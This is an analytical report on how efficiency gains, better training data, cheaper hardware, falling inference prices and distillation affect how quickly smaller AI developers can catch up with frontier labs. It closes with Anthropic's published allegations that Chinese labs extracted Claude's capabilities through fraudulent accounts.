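*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations by whether their savings depend on scale. Compute-independent innovations save a similar factor at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or do harm, in small runs and save a lot in large ones. From published results, the paper estimates savings of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, and it classes both as compute-dependent. None of the compute-independent innovations it reviewed reduced training operations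 by as much as twofold.

They tested some of these innovations in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each number below is the compute the baseline required divided by the compute required with the change, so a value under 1 means the change required more compute. Attention is the operation a Transformer uses to relate each token to earlier ones.

| Change | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
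|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, which relates each token to only some earlier ones | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps signals in the network within a stable range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the relative positions of tokens | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
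| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster implementation of attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent changes improved with model size, as predicted, but neither beat the baseline, so the large savings expected at greater scale are still inferred from other papers. The changes thought to be compute-independent lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiment covered only two sizes and one training length, so the drop could be an accident of the setup, but it doesn't support the idea that these changes save as much compute in large models as in small ones.

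The savings from new optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, also vary with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that some new optimisers gained more over the standard one, AdamW, as runs grew, reaching a factor of about 1.4. Muon, another recent optimiser, also beat AdamW, but by less at larger scales. Small experiments can therefore miss differences between methods that appear in larger runs.

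This gives developers with a lot of compute an advantage in finding new methods. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI about the Sanderson study, Josephson (2025) argues that compute-dependent methods are hard to discover and verify without large experiments. Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than independent researchers can afford.

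It is easier to use a method after someone else has found it. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train and performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. According to Josephson, the innovations that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. DeepSeek's compute budget was small compared with Meta's but still large enough for those methods to help. Whether a follower can benefit from a compute-dependent method depends on the absolute size of its training run, so such a method can exclude a university laboratory without excluding a company that has a tenth of the leader's compute.

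*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were making their runs larger, so the past bias towards large runs may not be inherent. Researchers with a fixed compute budget might instead find ways to use small runs better, as some academic laboratories already do.

### Better training data

Beren Millidge's essay *most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that data accounts for most of the progress credited to algorithms. It compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Their architectures and training methods are almost identical, he writes, yet Qwen3 performs far better, mainly because its data is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic (model-written) mathematics, code and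 multiple-choice questions. Millidge also cites the revenues of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, around $1 billion each, as a sign of how much developers value such material.

He proposed testing this directly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. It paired public text collections from 2019 to 2025 with publicly known training recipes from the same years, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2. The runs used between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and ten fairly easy benchmarks measured the results.

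At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so the benefits of new data and new recipes seem to partly overlap when measured in compute.

The advantage of better data may shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits more from the removal of poor text than a large model, which can absorb more of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run must repeat it many times. The experiment covered only pre-training and didn't test synthetic data or expert-written text, both of which leading companies use heavily. It supports Millidge's view for small models trained on public text, but doesn't show how far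 that view holds for leading models.

Mertens and colleagues' results also fit the data explanation. They found the largest compute savings at modest scores, while advances at the frontier came mainly from more compute. Better data, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could produce this pattern, but a design that pays off only in large runs would have produced the opposite.

The LSTM experiments don't contradict this, because Gundlach and colleagues compared losses on the same text, while the data experiment compared scores on tasks. Adding worked mathematics problems to the training data can greatly improve a model's mathematics without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages. One of Gundlach's co-authors, replying to a discussion of Millidge's essay, said that their paper makes no claim about how much data has contributed to capabilities in general.

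Epoch AI concludes that data and scale both matter, but doubts that either fully explains the fast rates of savings. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very large savings. But capabilities rose in the year before Epoch AI's essay without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do.

### A sceptical account

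*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that there has been much less algorithmic progress than the usual figures imply. Its author, who admits to having no experience training language models, estimates that apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The essay puts most other advances in separate categories. These include better data and methods for handling longer texts, and it considers the longer-text methods important but does not quantify them. Techniques such as reasoning training add abilities, and the essay does not count them as efficiency gains.

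Engineers also adapt software to particular chips, but a chip's peak speed limits the gains. When a company buys more chips, communication between them reduces efficiency, and engineers may work hard just to restore it. Counting their work as algorithmic progress and the new chips as extra compute would count part of the same gain twice. The essay suggests that this double counting inflates Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years.

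As a check, it considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a fall of roughly 600-fold. The essay suggests a plausible division:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (data) = 600.

Only the factors for learning algorithms and data reduce the number of training operations. Together they give a 40-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to the 1.57-fold in the data experiment. The agreement is encouraging, but the division into factors is guesswork and both results are for very small models.

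One reader of the essay objected that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models use more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and put the saving from Muon alone at about twofold. A co-author replied that the paper covers only the years up to 2023. The essay's treatment of post-training is a bigger weakness for measuring catch-up. If reasoning training lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it, a follower saves training compute whether or not anyone calls this efficiency. The sceptical account is plausible for the core algorithm, but it leaves out much of what followers gain.

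### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Suppose the leader reached some level of capability with 10^25 FLOP, and a follower has 10^24 available. If a new method cuts the compute needed tenfold at every scale, the follower can match that level.

If the new method is as scale-dependent as the move from LSTMs to Transformers, a tenfold saving at 10^25 FLOP shrinks to about fourfold at 10^24. The follower's run is then equivalent to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method, less than half of what it needs. The follower still gains a lot, but it has to wait for another improvement or find more compute.

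Savings from better data depend less on the size of the run, and some favour the follower. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web text by how closely it matches the tasks a model should learn, and estimates how much of it to keep. For one large collection, the best share to keep at 10^23 FLOP is the top 30%, and that share grows with compute to the power 0.25. A run ten times smaller should keep only about the top 17%. For a second collection, the share falls less sharply, from 10% to about 7%. The follower needs less text and can be more selective, but expert-written answers don't become cheaper because the model is smaller. Unless the follower can get similar material from public sources or another company's model, it spends a larger share of its budget on data than the leader does.

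If the sceptical account covered every source of savings, a follower would wait years for a tenfold cut in the compute needed. Better learning algorithms alone, at 30% a year, would take almost nine years. Recipes and public text together, at the data experiment's rate of 1.57-fold a year, would take about five. If the true rate is nearer tenfold a year, most of the saving must come from sources these estimates leave out, chiefly post-training, synthetic and expert-written data, and the outputs of stronger models.

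The gains from post-training may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning does little for a model that almost never succeeds at the task, and Forethought notes that small models tend to stop improving at a lower level of performance. No one has measured this effect as cleanly as the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. A follower with a tenth of a leading company's compute can probably pre-train a model strong enough to benefit, but a developer with a thousandth might see little improvement from the same post-training.

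## From compute to money: hardware, development costs and the price of use

A developer that needs a tenth of the compute for a training run usually pays less than a tenth of the price, because chips also get cheaper. Its total bill falls by much less, because it also pays for experiments, data and staff. The price of using the finished model follows a separate trend.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

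An older rule of thumb is that AI hardware performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Epoch AI now estimates that it has improved by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, so widely sold chips count for more.

Performance per dollar improves in jumps. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. A follower that buys chips just before a new generation arrives saves almost nothing from better hardware, but waiting a few months might cut its costs considerably.

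These figures cover only the purchase price of the chip, not servers, buildings or electricity, and many developers rent their chips. Rents depend on demand as well as on what the chips cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. If the resulting shortage lasts, chip owners can keep rents high and keep much of the benefit of the improvement for themselves.

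Epoch AI's measure also leaves out the speed a chip gains from working with shorter numbers, which some developers now use in training. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed about 50% higher with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. A developer that can train with 8-bit numbers without losing quality might therefore cut the cost of an operation by up to a third on the same chip.

Not every follower can buy the best hardware. In Epoch AI's data, the Blackwell-generation GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the older H100. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, offers only a third as much as the H100. That ratio stayed flat for as long as the H20 was on sale, so a company that could buy only H20s would have gained nothing from the hardware trend.

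### A $100 million run, repeated

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a final training run. At the speed and rent used earlier for DeepSeek-R1, that buys about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A follower wants to reach the same capability level one or two years later. If catch-up progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of g each year, and hardware improves by a factor of h, the run costs

$100 million / (g × h)^t

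after t years. The table uses threefold and tenfold for g. For h it uses the old rule of thumb, the new estimate, and no improvement at all.

| Catch-up progress per year | Hardware improvement per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | None | $33 million | $11 million |
| 3× | 1.3× | $26 million | $6.6 million |
| 3× | 1.49× | $22 million | $5.0 million |
| 10× | None | $10 million | $1.0 million |
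| 10× | 1.3× | $7.7 million | $590,000 |
| 10× | 1.49× | $6.7 million | $450,000 |

The rate of catch-up progress affects the cost far more than the rate of hardware improvement does. Over two years, raising the annual rate of catch-up progress from threefold to tenfold divides the cost by 11, while raising annual hardware improvement from 1.3-fold to 1.49-fold divides it by only 1.3.

The calculation assumes that every operation costs the same, which becomes less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning. Much of that work is generating answers, which Denain and Wu assume keeps chips much less busy than pre-training does. If chips run at 10% of their peak speed instead of 25%, each operation costs two and a half times as much. A follower whose savings depend on heavy post-training will therefore save proportionally less money than compute.

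### The cost of reproducing GPT-2

GPT-2 offers a check against real prices. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, nanochat's creator, on the two training runs behind the 600-fold fall in cost mentioned earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s.

The number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, or 221-fold, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3. Hardware also explains part of the drop in chip-hours, since an H100 is much faster than a TPU v3. If hardware accounts for a factor of 6, as suggested earlier, everything else reduced the total cost roughly 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

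This is well below the rates in the table. With threefold catch-up progress and 1.3-fold cheaper hardware, the run should now cost about $3 instead of $73. Scale may explain part of the difference, since some of the best-known improvements save little in very small runs. The tests also measure a base model, so they miss the gains from post-training. GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of matching a recent leader, but it shows that a high rate measured on large models cannot be assumed to hold for small ones.

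The $73 also covers only one successful run. Many of the improvements came from an earlier open project, modded-nanogpt, and the figure excludes the runs contributors used to find what worked.

### The run and the programme

The same omission caused much more confusion over DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many commentators took this for the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

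DeepSeek's report did not give the cost of the earlier work. If the final run took 22.6% of research compute, as at MiniMax, the total would be about $25 million. At OpenAI's share of 9.6%, it would be $58 million. Neither figure includes salaries or data.

These shares are rough. The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports of the company's spending, and Epoch AI compares that spending with the final runs of models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because MiniMax's total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's reported total covers only computing bought from other companies, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

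The absolute amounts differ far more than the shares. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent $5 billion. Even the two small companies spent most of this outside their final training runs, so companies behind the leaders also have to pay for experiments.

In the worked budget, the leader's whole programme costs about $1 billion if its $100 million run accounts for the same share of the total as OpenAI's. With threefold catch-up progress and 1.49-fold cheaper hardware, the follower's run a year later costs $22 million. Its programme costs about $99 million at MiniMax's share and about $182 million at Z.ai's. The leader's programme therefore costs 6 to 10 times as much as the follower's. Comparing the follower's run alone with the leader's whole programme would overstate the gap, putting it at more than 45 times.

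Even this assumes that experiments become cheaper along with the final run, which may not be true of all of them. Suppose the follower must spend $20 million on experiments, data and staff whenever it starts. Two years after the leader, its total is $25 million with threefold catch-up progress and $20.5 million with tenfold. The faster progress makes the final run about eleven times cheaper but lowers the total by less than a fifth. Once the run is cheap, further savings in training compute hardly reduce the total, and the follower's costs depend on how much of the leader's research it can avoid repeating.

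Compute is also only part of what a developer spends. According to Epoch AI, projections from late 2025 implied total expenses of $9.7 billion for Anthropic that year, including $4.1 billion for training its models. Followers in China pay lower wages. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### The price of equal performance

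A company that only wants to use a capability can pay a provider for each answer instead of training a model, and the price of an answer of a given quality has also been falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast this price fell. They took historical token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and always used the cheapest provider. They then calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests.

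They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years. The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 60%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. A value of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

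The main results cover only best-value models, which excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The last two columns cover only open-weight models, and brackets show 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all best-value models | Open-weight only | Open-weight, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
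| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× (0.7–32) | Too few models | Too few models |

The paper summarises the first column as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The programming estimate is very weak because it uses only 13 data points and its interval includes a rise in price.

The open-weight columns help separate the effect of better technology from that of shrinking profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices of proprietary models fall faster, the difference may reflect providers cutting their margins. On this reading, shrinking margins account for a factor of only about 1.2 a year in science but 2.5 in mathematics. That gap is large, given that a model's token prices are the same for both benchmarks, and some of it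 may reflect technical improvements that open-weight developers had not yet matched.

To remove the effect of hardware, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given level of performance falls by 30% a year. This is a little faster than the rule of thumb they cite, a 30% annual gain in performance per dollar, which lowers cost by only 23%. The choice makes little difference, since dividing the open-weight figures by 1.3 gives about 3.6 and dividing them by Epoch AI's newer 1.49 gives about 3.1.

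The choice of models affects the estimate more. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the estimate shows no improvement after the hardware adjustment. The threefold rate therefore describes the models with the lowest prices for their scores. That is reasonable for a buyer who can choose any model, but developers also design models for speed and for tasks outside these benchmarks.

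Prices fell fastest at high performance levels. In the top band of GPQA-Diamond scores, the price dropped 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. Abilities that are expensive when they first appear thus seem to get cheap quickly, while the prices of older ones have less room to fall.

Part of this saving comes from spending more on training. A developer can train a smaller model on more data until it matches a larger one, which makes every later answer cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting the compute per answer tenfold in ways like this takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Developers are already doing this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent ones train on 20 times more data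 per parameter than the Chinchilla study recommended. The price of use can therefore fall while the cost of training rises, so a falling price is not a measure of catch-up progress.

### Why price per token misleads

Providers charge by the token, and earlier studies tracked the price per token. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found that this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year at equal performance, depending on the task and the score. Gundlach and colleagues also count how many tokens the models use. They attribute their lower figures partly to including many more models and starting later, after the first rush of price cuts.

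Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, so the answer costs one cent. A new model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 8,000 tokens, including its reasoning, so its answer costs 1.6 cents. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the price of the answer has risen by 60%.

Epoch AI found that average output length was growing 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. If the price per token falls tenfold while output becomes five times as long, the price of an answer only halves.

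At the frontier, longer answers and larger models have raised the price of use more than cheaper tokens have lowered it. The price of running frontier models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Some of the progress in scores therefore came from paying more for answers. Among best-value models, scores on GPQA-Diamond rose by 1.30 logit units a year, but by only 0.68 with the price held constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. Price made less difference in mathematics, where the rates were 2.6 and 2.2.

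The evidence is thinner for the leading models themselves. In a sample of seven frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, controlling for price did not change the estimated rate of progress. But with so few models, and with prices rising over time, a regression can hardly separate the effect of price from that of release date. The steep rise in frontier prices is clearer than its contribution to progress.

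These trends make it cheaper for a follower to match last year's leader, but matching today's leader may require a growing budget to both train and run the model. Across the industry, total spending keeps rising because usage is growing faster than the unit cost of computing is falling, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

### Frontier performance on a home computer

A user with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without paying a provider. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

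Memory limits the size of the model a graphics card can run. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's RTX 5090 can hold a model with up to 40 billion parameters, assuming that users compress each parameter to about four bits and leave space for roughly 8,000 tokens of text. It then fitted one trend line to the best models within that limit and another to the best models overall, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

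| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B released in July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above OpenAI's o1, which had come out almost eight months earlier. It still trailed o1 on GPQA-Diamond, scoring 71% to o1's 75%.

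The lag in practice is probably longer than the first three rows suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, and the lag was longest where users judged the answers. Long reasoning also increases the working memory needed, from about 6.6 to 15 gibibytes at 20,000 tokens, a length some reasoning models reach on average. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with 32 billion parameters would then no longer fit on the card without further compression.

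Epoch AI has not updated this estimate, but *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives a more recent figure for a more expensive machine. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the score of the best open-weight model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The memory limit did not change, so the gain came from better models and stronger compression. The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 20 on the index is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 10.

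GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index with 51 after its release in December 2025. If both scores use that version, the laptop model was four points behind a five-month-old leader, which would fit a lag of less than a year. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that scored 47, fits on the laptop only when many of its parameters are compressed to roughly two bits. Compression that strong can lower quality, so if the uncompressed model was the one tested, the laptop version may be further behind.

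## Distillation: training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation lets a follower save compute by training its own model, the student, on the outputs of another developer's model, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without repeating all the training that produced them.

### From prompts to a tuned student

In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert treats distillation as the first stage of post-training. Lambert helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects.

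The developer first gathers prompts, typically about a million questions and tasks that cover the skills the student should learn. Lambert says prompts are now often the hardest part to get, especially those that come with a simulated environment for later reinforcement learning. The teacher then answers each prompt. For a reasoning model, the developer wants the teacher's working as well as its final answer. Lambert considers answers without the working very hard to train on, but OpenAI and Google hide the full working from users by default.

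The developer then filters the outputs. One common method is rejection sampling, in which a model tries each problem several times and the developer keeps only the attempts that reach the right answer. Finally, the student trains on the remaining text by predicting each next token, as it did in pre-training.

Distillation can work with a small number of the stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages.

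### Full probabilities or text alone

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities.

At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Write q(v) for the teacher's probability of token v, and p(v) for the student's. The original method adjusts the student to minimise

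−Σ q(v) log p(v),

summed over the whole vocabulary. Training on text alone minimises

−log p(y),

where y is the single token that the teacher wrote.

Suppose the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 60% and "wolf" 30%. A student trained on the full probabilities learns from one example that "wolf" was a close alternative. If the student is trained on the text alone, it sees only "dog" in that example and needs many samples to learn the same proportions. The two objectives are equal when averaged over enough unfiltered samples, so the text provides the same training signal with more noise.

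A company that copies a closed rival has to work from text, because providers don't release their models' full probabilities. A company that shrinks its own model can use those probabilities, along with the model's complete reasoning and unreleased versions. DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019, was an early example of training on full probabilities. It had 40% fewer parameters than Google's BERT and kept about 97% of its performance on a set of language tests. Meta later trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger teacher that was still in training, so the smaller models were trained on as much data as the teacher.

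Companies also use distillation to combine their own models. According to Interconnects, Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 by training three specialist models with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning a single model on their worked answers, and then training that model with more reinforcement learning. A mention of distillation in a technical report is therefore not evidence that a company copied a competitor.

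### What R1 passed on to smaller models

In January 2025 DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for several existing models, including four sizes of Qwen2.5. The training set had 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the students' scores with R1's on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
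|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The tuning took very little compute. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the largest student, some 5,000 times less than R1's estimated 4 × 10^24. That figure excludes the student's own pre-training. If the student trained on 18 trillion tokens, as the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did, its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as R1 in total. Distillation saved compute only in the last step, which turned an ordinary model into one that reasons nearly as well as R1.

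The smaller students used less compute overall but lost more ability. By the same calculation, the 7-billion-parameter student needed about a fifth of R1's compute. It kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% of R1's scores on the other two tests. The smallest student still scored 84% on MATH, but it scored 34% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would average 25%.

### A huge saving on one test, a modest one on many

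Epoch AI also estimated how much the distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score. The reduction was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. The students and teacher were the same for both tests, so most of the difference must come from the tests themselves.

These savings depend on how quickly scores rise with ordinary pre-training. Suppose ten times the compute adds 5 points on a mathematics test, and distillation adds 15. An undistilled model would then need

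10^(15/5) = 1,000

times the compute to catch up. On a science test where ten times the compute adds 15 points, a 10-point gain from distillation is worth only 10^(10/15), or about 4.6 times the compute. A useful but limited improvement can thus look enormous when extra pre-training does little for the same test.

The tests also differ in how much they depend on reasoning and factual knowledge. A few billion tokens can teach a student to break a problem into steps and check them, but cannot contain all the facts that a large model learns in pre-training. The original Qwen2.5 models didn't reason at length, so some of the gain on MATH comes from reasoning training in general, which the student might have got without R1.

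The evidence on broad ability is weaker and suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its recipe combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. The token count also excludes the compute used to make the data. Lambert reports that his team used millions of chip-hours to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3, on the scale of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, though on different chips.

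Judging by their speed, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Their smaller size mainly makes them cheaper to run, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that saving into training compute.

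Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay, concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for near-frontier ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilling a single narrow skill can reduce compute much further. Michael Kratsios made a similar distinction in a White House memo of April 2026, warning that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

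### What the follower still has to do itself

Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that followers use a teacher's answers mostly as a starting point. The larger gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which requires the student to learn from its own attempts. Another model's transcript doesn't contain the student's mistakes and may include steps the student would almost never try. Lambert adds that generating the attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so having a teacher doesn't spare the follower that compute.

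A teacher makes it easier for a model to start learning from its own successes. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If training on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, it has about the same chance in ten attempts.

A follower without a teacher model can run the extra attempts itself. DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning to turn a pre-trained base model into one of its reasoning models. Millidge says this was less efficient and the result was slightly wonky, but it worked. He thinks getting those first successes is rarely the main difficulty. Developers struggle more to build varied tasks that models can't cheat on and programs that grade the answers reliably, and they have to do this work themselves.

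A student model can't get far beyond its teacher by imitation alone, but filtering the teacher's outputs can help it go further. If a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, at least one of eight attempts will be correct 94% of the time. Training on only the correct solutions can make the student more reliable than the teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. Surpassing the teacher is harder when answers are difficult to check, because the student then learns the teacher's errors too.

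The strongest model is not always the best teacher. The Olmo team and the team at OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning data, found it hard to update their methods to use the strongest models, and a smaller model was often a better teacher. Researchers have also seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so a follower has to experiment to find out which outputs help.

Timing also limits distillation, because a follower can't train on a model's outputs until it can use the model. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came too late to have helped train Kimi-K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A leader can delay followers longer by keeping its best model private or choosing who may use it.

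### The alleged copying of Claude

The largest public figures come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two US senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of doing the same through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

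| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

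*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy organisation SCSP, puts the total at at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. SCSP stresses that these are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. The Alibaba campaign allegedly ran from 22 April to 5 June, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day.

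Anthropic has since published a larger figure for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. This may include the 28.8 million from June, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice. The company's September report accused seven China-based labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

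The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how useful they were. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thinks their total could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's data for this stage of tuning came to only 20 billion tokens. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, although on the same assumption they would come to about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, close to the amount used to train the R1 students. But DeepSeek used some of them to grade answers and rewrite sensitive replies, which would do much less to transfer reasoning.

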